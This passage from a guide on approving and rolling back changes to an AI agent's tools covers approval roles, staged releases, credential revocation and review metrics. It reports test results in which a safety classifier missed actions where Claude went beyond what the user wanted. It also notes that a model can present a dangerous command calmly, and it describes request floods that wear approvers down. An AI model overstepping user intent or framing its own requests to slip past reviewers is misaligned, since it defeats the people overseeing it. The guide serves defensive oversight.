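The case against using the software is that it makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the second sample was so small, the true share of such actions let through could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic advises against using it in place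 of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

Neither test measured how well software judges a changed tool definition. For now, automatic approval suits changes that a fixed rule can settle, such as a library update that meets conditions the company wrote in advance. Past approvals are a poor basis for such a rule because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, they may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure.

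### Who may approve

In ChatGPT's business plans, authorised developers at larger customers can connect and test a server, but only administrators and owners can publish it for the company. The support company could divide the work similarly. The tool's owner in customer support would confirm that the agent needs the change, and a reviewer who didn't request it would confirm that the security property still holds. Anyone on duty should be able to block a tool, because losing some work to a mistaken block is better than risking a leak of records through a mistaken approval.

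The agent must never approve its own tools, and it shouldn't write the argument for approving them either. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an approval request show the runtime's own warning before the agent's explanation, since a model can describe a dangerous command calmly. The runtime should also never answer a request by itself. Four of the five runtimes tested would wait indefinitely for an answer, so an agent working overnight could sit idle until morning.

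TrueFoundry's gateway avoids that problem. It refuses the call, tells the agent that approval is pending, and lets it try again later. Repeated calls for the same tool and requester share one request, which matters because an attacker can try to wear an approver down. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, a flood of requests always succeeded against one type of simulated approver when there were no limits, and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time under most designs with limits.

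### Release in stages, and be ready to go back

The support company could release an approved tool gradually, first giving the agent `book_repair_visit` for 5% of tickets. If a fault affects one ticket in 100 and the company handles 1,000 tickets a week, a one-week trial covers 50 tickets, with a 39% chance that the fault appears. A longer trial would be more likely to reveal ordinary mistakes, but it would do little to expose an attacker, who can wait until it ends. It also can't reveal harm that nobody is measuring.

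To be able to roll back a local server later, the operator should store the approved package with all its dependencies, because the public store may have deleted them by then. AWS recommends switches at the gateway that can turn off a single tool without redeploying the agent. For a remote server, switching the tool off may be the only rollback available.

Rolling back a tool restores its old code but doesn't undo what the tool has already done, such as sending an email or stealing a password. After the ShadyPanda campaign became public, The Hacker News (2025) relayed advice to remove the extensions and replace credentials. If a change to an agent's tool looks hostile, the operator should revoke every credential the tool could read, at the service that issued it. Blocking the tool at the gateway isn't enough, because a hostile server can keep using a token it has already received. Microsoft's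 draft lets an operator end a gateway session immediately; otherwise, sessions last an hour by default. Ending the session closes the agent's connection to the gateway, but a database password that the tool uses would still work.

The operator should also withdraw the old approval. Otherwise, a tool the company removed as unsafe could come back without a new review, as a dropped permission can in Chrome.

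### Measure whether the process works

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the change to the first alert | The supplier may not reveal when the change happened, and changes that nobody detected are missing |
| Time to decide | From the alert to an approval or rejection | It looks excellent if reviewers approve everything at a glance |
| Share of calls on unreviewed tools | Calls to tools in a state that nobody had approved, divided by all calls | Undetected changes count as reviewed until somebody finds them |
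| Planted changes caught | Test changes rejected, divided by test changes made | Easy tests give a flattering result |

For both times, the operator should report the longest case as well as the median, and include changes that are still waiting. If the operator doesn't know when a remote change happened, the time of the last matching check is the earliest it could have happened.

The third measure is the share of calls that went to an unreviewed tool, which depends on how long a change goes unnoticed and how often the tool is used. Suppose the support agent handles 1,000 tickets a week with three calls each, one of them to `lookup_customer`, and a change to that tool goes unnoticed for one day. About 143 of the week's 3,000 calls, or 4.8%, then went to an unreviewed tool. If the operator discovers a change a month later, it should recalculate the old figure. It should also count calls that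 can send data out separately, because a low overall share could hide a few very damaging ones.

Planted changes test the people as well as the software, and the operator knows when each one happened. Anthropic's experiment is a good model, since the testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring and nothing dangerous ran when they approved the command. The support company could do the same on a test server by adding an argument for the customer's full record, moving the server to another host, or changing the code but not the definition. It should record separately whether the software raised an alert and whether the reviewer rejected the change. Some planted changes should be harmless, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

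A few tests can't show that the miss rate is low. If the company plants one harmful change a month and catches all 12 in a year, the true miss rate for changes of that kind could still be as high as 22%. A single miss is more informative, because the company can trace where the change got through and fix that step.
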